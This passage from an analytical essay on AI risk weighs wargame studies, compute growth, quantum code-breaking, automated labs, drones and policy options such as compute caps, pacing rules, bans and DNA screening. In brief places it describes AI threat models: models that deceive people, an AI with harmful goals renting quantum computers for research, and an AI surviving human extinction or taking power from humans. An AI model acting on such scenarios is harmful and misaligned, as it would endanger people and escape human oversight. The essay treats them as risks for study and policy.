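*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, and language models simulating their teams, responded to an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed considerably in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The experts were playing a game, so the study cannot show what a real president would do.

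The wargames are relevant to P2 only if leaders give models a role in their decisions. Even a model that only advises could influence a tired official with ten minutes to decide, if it presents retaliation as the obvious choice. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that a language model will be a cautious adviser, but they provide little evidence about how much models would change the chance of war.

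### What a limit on frontier models would change

A limit on frontier models would affect cyberattacks most directly. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. A rule against training models specifically to hack would therefore miss much of the problem. To limit hacking ability, regulators would have to restrict either general progress, which would also hold back useful programming tools, or access to the finished models. A limit would come too late to change what existing open-weight models can do.

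The effect of limiting AI on nuclear danger would depend on how AI adds to that danger. A system that classifies satellite images or detects submarines by sound can be a military program trained on sensor data for that one purpose. It might use far less compute than a frontier model and be unable to write or converse, so a limit defined by compute or general ability would probably not cover it. The armed forces might also be exempt. Reducing the danger from these systems would require rules on military AI or agreements between nuclear states.

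Limits on frontier models are more relevant to cyberattacks on command systems, because those attacks depend on skills that AISI tests. Such limits would also affect the quality of the language models that officials might consult, though less capable models would not necessarily give safer advice. They would do little about false recordings, which people can already make with small models.

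## AI and advanced hardware

Cyberattacks that use AI require computers to run the model, and biological attacks require someone to handle cells and chemicals. Better hardware could ease both constraints. More AI chips make models more capable and let more copies work at once, while robots, drones and automated laboratories let software act on physical objects. Quantum computers, by contrast, threaten encryption whether or not anyone combines them with AI.

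### More chips, better models, more copies

Extra chips let developers train more capable AI models and run more copies of them. This can make AI more powerful in combination with any other technology, even though the chips cannot cause a disaster by themselves.

Capability grows with training compute, but with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell as roughly the 0.05 power of compute. Ten times the compute therefore reduced the loss by only about 11 percent. Small improvements like this have still brought important abilities, such as writing working programs.

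The number of copies of a model that can run at once grows in proportion to compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × N × D operations, and producing one token takes about 2 × N. The compute used for training is therefore enough to produce about 3 × D tokens. Meta trained its 2023 model LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for 21 days. In theory, the same chips could produce 4.2 trillion tokens in another 21 days. A copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 90 million in that time, so the chips could run about 46,000 copies at once. Chips are less efficient at producing text than at training, but even a tenth as many copies would be a large workforce. Amodei expects the computers that train a very powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it by around 2027.

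Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, found in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In early 2026, it estimated that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 36, though shortages of electricity or money could slow the growth. Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

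Extra compute increases the danger most when an attack is carried out entirely in software. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. If cheaper chips let an attacker make five times as many attempts, and a better model doubled each attempt's chance of success, the attacker would have ten times as many successes. Extra compute would help less in biology, because a thousand copies of a model could read the literature and propose designs, but cells would still take days to grow and need someone to look after them.

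Defenders can run more copies too, and the companies that own most of the chips have good reasons to look for flaws in their own software. More compute is therefore good evidence for P2 in cybersecurity but does not settle P3. It could also make the end of a limit more abrupt, since chips that accumulated during the limit (a hardware overhang) could all be put to use at once.

### The case that quantum computers are worse

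In 2022, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and the legal scholar Mauritz Kop warned in the *Foreign Policy* article *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence* that quantum computing could wreak havoc, "especially if it is combined with AI". They thought governments had already failed to control AI, which companies and states were using for surveillance, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. A quantum computer, they wrote, might do in seconds what would take an ordinary one millions of years, and criminals could use it to read bank records and private messages. They wanted quantum computing to be regulated before it matured.

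Wadhwa and Kop were much clearer about codes than about combining quantum computing with AI. The Next Web's reply to their article, *AI is far more dangerous than quantum computing* (2022), reports that they also wanted governments to guard patents and trade secrets with controls like those of the Cold War. It objects that anyone with an internet connection can build or run an AI model, while a quantum computer costs millions or billions of dollars. This is a good reason to expect fewer people to misuse quantum computers, but the cost would not stop a government, and companies already rent out small quantum computers over the internet.

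In *Quantum Event Horizon*, a later essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, Kop makes the bolder prediction that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years". He expects them to break today's encryption and run simulations for financial forecasting, and he worries about an agent "exponentially more intelligent than a human". He proposes an international body for quantum AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

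His prediction combines two claims that need separate tests. It is easy to build an agent that can send a job to a quantum computer, and if someone builds a quantum computer large enough to break codes, an agent could use that too. But access to a quantum computer would make the agent more intelligent only if quantum computers were better than conventional computers at the calculations behind AI.

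### What a qubit can do

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Physicists describe a qubit, the basic unit of information in a quantum computer, with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the square of each amplitude's size is the probability of that result. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A set of 300 qubits has about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of particles in the known universe.

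This is why people often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. Wadhwa and Kop thought it might try combinations so fast that it could break codes "by brute force almost instantaneously". But measuring 300 qubits gives only 300 bits. If every possible answer has the same amplitude, the measurement picks one at random, which is no better than guessing.

A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out. Amplitudes can be negative, so if two routes to a wrong answer have amplitudes of +½ and −½, they add up to zero and the computer never gives that answer. If the two routes to the right answer both have amplitudes of +½, they add up to 1 and the computer always gives it. Programmers know how to arrange this only for certain problems.

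Factoring is one of them. Suppose someone wants to factor 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period. An algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 uses interference on a quantum computer to find it quickly.

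Without a pattern like this, the gain is much smaller. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps. In an unsorted list of a million items, it takes about 800 steps instead of an average of 500,000. A quantum computer would need about 2⁶⁴ steps in sequence to find a key by brute force for AES-128, a common method of encrypting stored data, as Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues explain in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Even at a million steps a second, that would take more than 500,000 years.

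### The falling cost of breaking codes

Shor's algorithm threatens public-key encryption, which lets two computers exchange secrets without already sharing a key. It also lets software makers sign updates so that customers can check their source. The main forms are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve encryption, which depends on a related problem and also protects Bitcoin. Anyone who could break them could read private traffic and forge signatures. A forged signature on an update could allow an attack like NotPetya, which also spread through a trusted program.

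Qubits make errors, so engineers spread the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many "physical" ones. Estimates of the size of a code-breaking machine usually count the physical qubits. For RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA encryption, the best-known estimate in 2019 was 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced that to fewer than a million running for less than a week. He assumed that one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that the machine can check for errors every microsecond.

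Researchers have since published much lower estimates. In March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gave Google's estimate that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption in minutes. On the same day, the start-up Oratomic published estimates for machines that use single atoms as qubits. *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption?* (Andersen and Greplova, 2026) explains that such machines need fewer qubits because atoms can move and interact with distant atoms, but that each operation takes about a thousand times as long as on a chip.

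The lowest estimate of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 within days comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits", in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 22,593 cat qubits would be enough. This assumes that a qubit would last about 100 years before suffering the rare kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only about an hour, the attack would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

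| Code | Kind of machine | Physical qubits | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Superconducting chip (2019) | 20 million | 8 hours | Żarski and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | Superconducting chip (2025) | Under 1 million | Under a week | Żarski and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits (2026) | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Pappalardo and colleagues |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting chip (2026) | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Babbush and Neven |
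| 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms (2026) | 26,000 | About 10 days | Andersen and Greplova |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms (2026) | 10,000 | Almost 3 years | Andersen and Greplova |

None of these machines exists. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. A Harvard-led team demonstrated error correction with 448 atoms, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). Another laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms but had not used them to compute as of spring 2026, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

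Counting qubits also makes the gap look smaller than it is. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that included 468 "T gates", operations that are especially hard to protect from errors. Google's attack would need up to 1,200 logical qubits, about 17 times as many. But it would also need 90 million Toffoli gates. Each of these usually takes several T gates, so the number of hard-to-protect operations would have to grow at least 190,000-fold.

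Error rates are falling quickly. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Helios, a 98-qubit machine made by the company Quantinuum, had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking in tests, compared with 772 for Willow. At five per million, 90 million operations would still produce about 450 errors, and even one could ruin the result. But Quantinuum (2026) found that errors fell by a factor of 12 each time it used the next larger version of its error-correcting code. If that continued for three more steps, the expected number of errors would fall to about 0.3. Each logical qubit would then need 127 physical qubits instead of 37, and the whole attack would need about 150,000. This rough calculation is probably too optimistic because it assumes that computing with data is no harder than storing it.

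Quantinuum plans to have a large error-corrected quantum computer by 2029, and Google wants to replace its own vulnerable encryption by the same year. Company schedules often slip, but Google's researchers warn that progress could come suddenly rather than steadily, because it depends on overcoming particular obstacles.

Shor's algorithm, which would let a powerful enough quantum computer break common forms of encryption, needs no AI, so limiting AI would do little to reduce this threat. AI might increase the damage by sorting through millions of stolen messages, but the speed of the quantum computer would matter more. A machine that took ten days per key could break only 36 keys a year, while one that took ten minutes could break more than 50,000. In *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, Schiffer (2022) thinks code-breaking is unlikely to have much effect on extinction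 risk, because other forms of encryption seem to resist quantum attack. The harm could still be very large if hospitals or power companies were slow to adopt them.

### Would quantum computers make AI smarter?

Kop's prediction would be more alarming if quantum computers could train better models. Many researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for machine learning, some of which are exponentially faster in theory than classical ones. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues surveyed them in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) and concluded that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers were unlikely to meaningfully affect deep learning, the method behind today's AI, in the next decade or two.

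One obstacle is getting data in and out of a quantum computer. An algorithm whose number of steps equals the base-2 logarithm of the amount of data would need only about 43 steps for the 10¹³ tokens in a large training set. But if the computer has to load the tokens one at a time, loading takes 10¹³ steps and the advantage is gone. Quantum random access memory would avoid this by letting the computer access many items in superposition, but engineers are far from building a practical version. The result is also hard to read, because each measurement destroys the quantum state and gives only a few bits. Reading out billions of weights would mean repeating the calculation billions of times.

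Quantum computers also perform each operation extremely slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a superconducting machine is at a disadvantage of a factor of about 10¹³ compared with ordinary AI chips. Its operations take about 1,000 times as long, error correction slows it another hundredfold, and a dollar spent on ordinary chips buys about 10⁸ times as many operations in parallel. An algorithm that needs √N steps instead of N therefore breaks even when 10¹³ × √N = N, or N = 10²⁶. For example, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that using Grover's algorithm to find the best training settings would be worthwhile only for a search of about 10²⁴ experiments, while the largest search they knew of had several hundred.

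Some claimed advantages of quantum computers have disappeared because someone found a better ordinary algorithm. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum method for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known alternative. Two years later, Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that was slower than theirs, but not exponentially slower. Others have extended her approach to more machine learning problems, but it doesn't work for every quantum algorithm, and nobody has found anything similar for Shor's algorithm.

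In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues published a proposal that seemed more promising. They turned the whole training of a neural network into one enormous system of linear equations, which a quantum computer could in principle solve exponentially faster than an ordinary one. In November 2026, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues estimated in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* how large a model would have to be before this method became faster than training on an ordinary computer.

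In the most favorable comparison, which included only the time to solve the equations, the quantum computer became faster at about 1,000 parameters, though the calculation would take about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Including the time to load the data and read the answer moved the crossover to about a million parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds. For the whole training process, the crossover lay beyond 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds. A model with 10²⁰ parameters would be over 100 million times as large as DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model of 2024, and 10¹⁹ seconds is about 300 billion years, more than 20 times the age of the universe.

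The figure of 300 billion years is not a forecast, because Wolf and colleagues compared the quantum machine with a single slow processor and allowed neither side to work in parallel. They say parallel work could cut the times drastically. Ordinary AI chips already work together by the thousands, but nobody has shown how to split up this kind of quantum calculation in practice. If only the ordinary computer became faster, the quantum one would need an even larger model to beat it.

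Several other assumptions favor the quantum computer. The analysis gives it very fast operations, ignores part of the overhead of error correction, and in the main comparison requires it to return only 100 numbers, while ordinary training returns every weight. Even past the crossover, the quantum method could be at most about 100 times as fast. Ordinary training calculates how to adjust the weights at each of 100 steps, while the quantum method makes that calculation once, on an ordinary computer, and leaves the rest to the quantum machine.

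Wolf and colleagues studied only one method, and a better algorithm could produce a different result. But there is currently little reason to think that a quantum computer would make an AI agent more intelligent within five years. Kop's agents could be dangerous with access to a code-breaking machine, but so could a person with the same access.

### AI's help in building quantum computers

AI already helps quantum computers correct errors. While a quantum computer runs, a program called a decoder works out from a stream of measurements which qubits have gone wrong. It must do this fast, because the qubits collect more errors while they wait. Neural networks are good at this kind of pattern recognition, and Quantinuum uses AI decoders in its system. In *When Quantum Meets AI*, Hur (2026) simulated two neural decoders and counted the errors caused by waiting. The faster decoder gave a small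 but useful gain, with error correction working at physical error rates below 1.04 percent, compared with 0.97 percent for the slower one.

AI also helps with the algorithms. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes an "agentic" formalization of attacks on RSA-2048 and an elliptic curve, meaning that AI agents helped write the mathematics in a language a computer can check. Google had kept the circuits for its elliptic-curve attack secret and published only a proof that they existed. Within three months, another group openly published a design that needed comparable resources for the main step. A public contest to improve that step followed, and by late July the best entry scored more than 50 percent better than the reference design, though the two counted resources somewhat differently. Żarski and colleagues call this progress "partly AI-assisted".

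AI may therefore make code-breaking possible sooner, which would give P2 some support. Nobody has measured how much sooner. Human researchers had already lowered the estimates a great deal, and the machines still have to be built. Decoders are also small, specialized networks, so a limit on frontier models would probably not cover them.

### Simulating dangerous molecules

Schiffer considers simulation a greater danger than code-breaking. A molecule's behavior depends on quantum mechanics, and the number of values needed to describe it grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so ordinary computers soon have to approximate it. A quantum computer can represent the molecule directly. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* (2026) describes a simulation of magnetism on 64 logical qubits, at a scale that can be extremely difficult for ordinary computers.

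Schiffer argues that such simulations would speed up technology in general before people had learned to control it. He also imagines researchers using computers to test ways of making a virus more dangerous, which would let more of them do this work outside a secure laboratory. He suggests that an AI with harmful goals could rent a quantum computer over the internet and do research without persuading human scientists to help.

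Schiffer also acknowledges that simulation could help researchers find medicines, vaccines and catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It might also make research on viruses safer by replacing experiments from which a real virus could escape. He still thinks the risks should count for more, because humanity could not recover from extinction. That argument works only if simulation would increase the overall risk of extinction, which he does not show.

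The virus scenario is the weakest part of Schiffer's argument. Whether a virus spreads among people depends on cells, immune systems and behavior, and a precise simulation of one molecule would reveal little about them. Schiffer calls the scenario hypothetical and cites specialists who think engineering a pandemic is much harder than outsiders suppose. Simulation could be more useful for toxic chemicals or explosives, where the properties of a single molecule matter more. But the 2022 experiment with drug-design software showed that candidate toxic molecules are already easy to generate without a quantum computer.

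AI could make quantum simulation more useful by choosing which molecules to study, and researchers could use the results to train ordinary AI models to predict the properties of similar molecules. This is a plausible route from quantum computing to better scientific AI, and it avoids having to load huge data sets into a quantum computer. There is no evidence yet that it has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

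### Laboratories that run themselves

Advice from a chatbot is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out, but machines could carry it out for them. Automated laboratories are the best-documented example. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* that it had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, rather than in living cells.

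GPT-5 proposed mixtures for producing a protein, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 percent compared with the previous record.

People had built the laboratory and set the goal, and they prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded them, supervised the equipment and improved the procedures. Other software checked that the robots could physically carry out each proposed experiment before they started. The problem also suited automation because the model was adjusting the proportions of known ingredients, and the protein glowed, so the robots could quickly measure how much each mixture had made. OpenAI had tested only that protein, in one production system.

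Growing a virus is less convenient because cells need care over many days, contamination can ruin the work, and a failed experiment may not reveal what went wrong. The result weakens the objection that AI cannot do laboratory work, but it doesn't show that an amateur could order a pathogen from an automated laboratory. An outsider would also have to get the order past the company that owned the laboratory. A government with its own automated laboratory would not face that check, though it could already employ trained scientists.

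### Drones and robots

Drones are already killing people in large numbers, mostly under human control. AI can let a drone continue its mission when the pilot loses contact. A panel of United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data connection, though it did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers with them at several air bases. Pilots flew the drones remotely, but the service said that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route.

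Some of those bombers could carry nuclear weapons. The attack did not lead to a nuclear response, but it is a real example of a danger Acton described, in which a conventional operation damages forces that a country also relies on for deterrence. Cheap autonomous drones could make such operations easier and more common.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they do not need a person to control each one. A few people could launch a thousand drones that might otherwise need a thousand pilots. They would still have to obtain the drones. If half got through and each of those killed two people (invented figures), killing 1,000 people would take 1,000 drones and the explosives to arm them. A terrorist group would find it hard to collect so many without attracting attention, but the number is small for a state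 at war. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024. P2 is therefore more convincing for massacres by states or well-supplied militias than for attacks by individuals. The software that guides a drone to its target can run on a small chip, so a limit on frontier models would do little to stop it.

General-purpose robots are much less advanced. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. Most repeat a few movements in a place engineers have arranged for them. Language models are starting to make robots more flexible. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in 2025, could follow spoken instructions to fold paper or pack a snack into a bag. These skills are impressive for a robot but fall far short of what it would need to run an unfamiliar laboratory or repair a power station.

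Robots matter most in the human extinction scenario. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep operating after society had collapsed. It would need electricity, spare parts and working computers, all of which people now provide. Each year the number of industrial robots grows by less than a tenth, while AI computing power has been more than tripling, so an AI could become very capable long before it had enough machines to survive without people.

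## Limiting AI, banning it, or guarding the other technology

Suppose a government fears that AI will help someone make a dangerous virus. It could limit AI, for example by letting only approved laboratories use the most capable models for biology. It could ban the development of more capable models. Or it could leave AI alone and guard the other technology, by requiring the companies that make DNA to check every order. A government can do more than one of these at once. Amodei proposes limits on AI and has also signed a letter supporting checks on DNA orders.

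### Four kinds of limit

Limits on AI can apply to the size of training runs, the pace of development, particular abilities or who may use a model.

Regulators can express a limit on size as a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. By the rule of thumb given earlier, Meta's LLaMA-65B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed it but ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴.

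A fixed cap becomes looser as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run just under the cap could after three years produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into more efficient methods.

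A limit on pace controls how soon a company may take the next step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026).

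The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast development already is. If a company needs 12 months to develop each new model, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter. If AI has shortened development to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. A waiting period would therefore slow a runaway acceleration a lot and ordinary progress only a little.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different way to slow AI, in which companies would reduce the share of their compute that they spend on making models more capable. In one example, this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. A company could make up for the cut by buying more chips. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and 20 percent of a total 3.3 times as large equals 66 percent of the original.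 A company whose compute grew at that rate would be only about a year behind where it would have been without the rule.

Developers can limit particular abilities by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models knew much less about such threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, which makes the method promising for open-weight models, since users can retrain them. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a search tool might undo part of the benefit. Filtering is also less suitable for hacking, an ability that AISI thinks increasingly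 comes from general programming skill.

A limit on users restricts who can use a model without reducing what the model can do. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. A company can enforce such a limit only while it keeps the model's weights on its own servers.

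### When a limit becomes a ban

Some proposals are hard to classify. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drafted an international agreement that would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers used more than that for some leading models of 2025. The agreement would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither for smaller runs.

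The agreement is better described as a ban on frontier development than as a limit on size. Developers could still train models within the size limit, and people could keep using existing ones, but the draft also forbids research that would make general models more capable without more compute. A company therefore could not lawfully build a better general model, even if it went slowly and accepted close supervision.

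A pause with no end date is another difficult case. The MIRI agreement would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. It is not meant to be permanent. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a record of several years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and governments could examine such a record. But for P5, the likely length of a pause matters more than what people call it, because someone who needs a new medicine now could lose as much from a 30-year pause as from a permanent ban.

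A ban on one use of AI is much narrower than a ban on AI development. On September 23, 2026, Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). Companies could still train models of any size under such a ban. It is closest to a limit on users, because it restricts what people may do with a model.

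The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a precedent. It forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons but allows peaceful research. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023), Javorsky credited the treaty with letting biotechnology develop at a responsible pace and recommended a similar approach to AI. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after joining it. The treaty also covers biological weapons that states make with AI, so Amodei's ban would add little unless it gave governments or companies new duties, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

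### The case for limits

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, and argued that no company or country could slow development alone.

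Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* says the signers asked for mechanisms that would make coordination possible later. They were not yet asking for a slowdown. This is a good reason to support the letter even for someone unsure about P2. Some research on monitoring will be wasted if a slowdown never proves necessary, but if one does, governments that have not developed the tools may be unable to agree on it in time.

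In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes three steps:

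- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's argument depends on what people would do with the extra time. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

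Most of this work concerns how AI itself behaves rather than how people misuse it. But a slowdown could also give defenders time to repair software and start screening DNA orders before more capable models arrive. They may not use that time well, since a water company that has put off replacing old equipment for ten years may continue to do so.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, proposed a limit on size at a conference in October 2026. He fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves beyond human control. According to NDTV Profit, he wants governments to monitor large-scale computing and license major training runs, while smaller laboratories, start-ups and other businesses continue to develop practical applications. The plan is appealing because it would burden few companies. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, so inspectors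 would have relatively few sites to check, and a hospital training a small model to read X-rays would not need a license.

Turner's plan is best suited to dangers that grow with an AI's general ability, such as hacking. It would miss most of the small, specialized systems described earlier, including the software that guides drones.

Other critics object to letting the industry set its own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might benefit from rules that kept rivals from catching up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports voluntary standards because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

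Amodei's November essay relies more on law. Besides the waiting period, he wants risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. The government could block models it considered unsafe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these measures but doubts they will be strict enough. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without being candid. He also says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. But Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October and kept no veto over what they publish.

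### The case for a ban

The Future of Life Institute organized the Superintelligence Statement in 2025, and the AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures by late that year. The signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. They define superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about how soon it could exist. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks it is getting close, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says today's systems are nowhere near human abilities in general.

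A rule against superintelligence is hard to enforce because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce it. Scher and colleagues set their cap low for this reason. Outside monitored facilities, they would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

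Scher and colleagues think licensing is too weak because regulators, like the companies, do not know how to align a superintelligence and so would not know what to check before granting a license. They also think it would be reckless to keep developing AI until a model proved dangerous, because governments would then have to control everyone who ran that model as well as everyone who trained new ones. They argue that no country can solve the problem alone, since an American halt might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

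Scher and colleagues do not expect defenses to solve the problem either. Attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons. With others, such as software, AI may be able to exploit flaws before defenders have finished using it to repair them. Superintelligence might also create new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology, and they consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. This claim is much stronger than their evidence, because nobody knows what such a system could invent. The argument about delayed repairs is more convincing, since engineers have often been slow to repair known flaws.

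MIRI's researchers think the difference p₁ − p₂ in P5 is large because ordinary limits would leave much of the danger in place. But they think this mainly because they fear that AI will take power from humans. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone who accepts P1 to P5 but thinks developers can control their models would need another reason to prefer a ban to a strict limit.

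A ban on new development would also leave existing dangers in place. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using current AI, and nobody could recall the open-weight models people have already downloaded. If those models give an attacker some help, the agreement would mainly stop that help from growing.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. After the pause, development would presumably continue under limits.

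### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy custom DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, examine close matches, and check who the customer is before shipping. Someone who has learned from a chatbot how to build a virus would still need the DNA, so screening can stop an attacker even after AI has helped them.

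In a letter published on June 3, 2026, Altman, Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and dozens of scientists and security experts asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories considered screening among the most effective and least restrictive protections available. They also wanted companies to keep records of orders, which would help investigators trace someone who bought a dangerous sequence in pieces. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Google alertam EUA sobre risco de armas biológicas* (2026) adds that they wanted the rules to cover the machines that make DNA.

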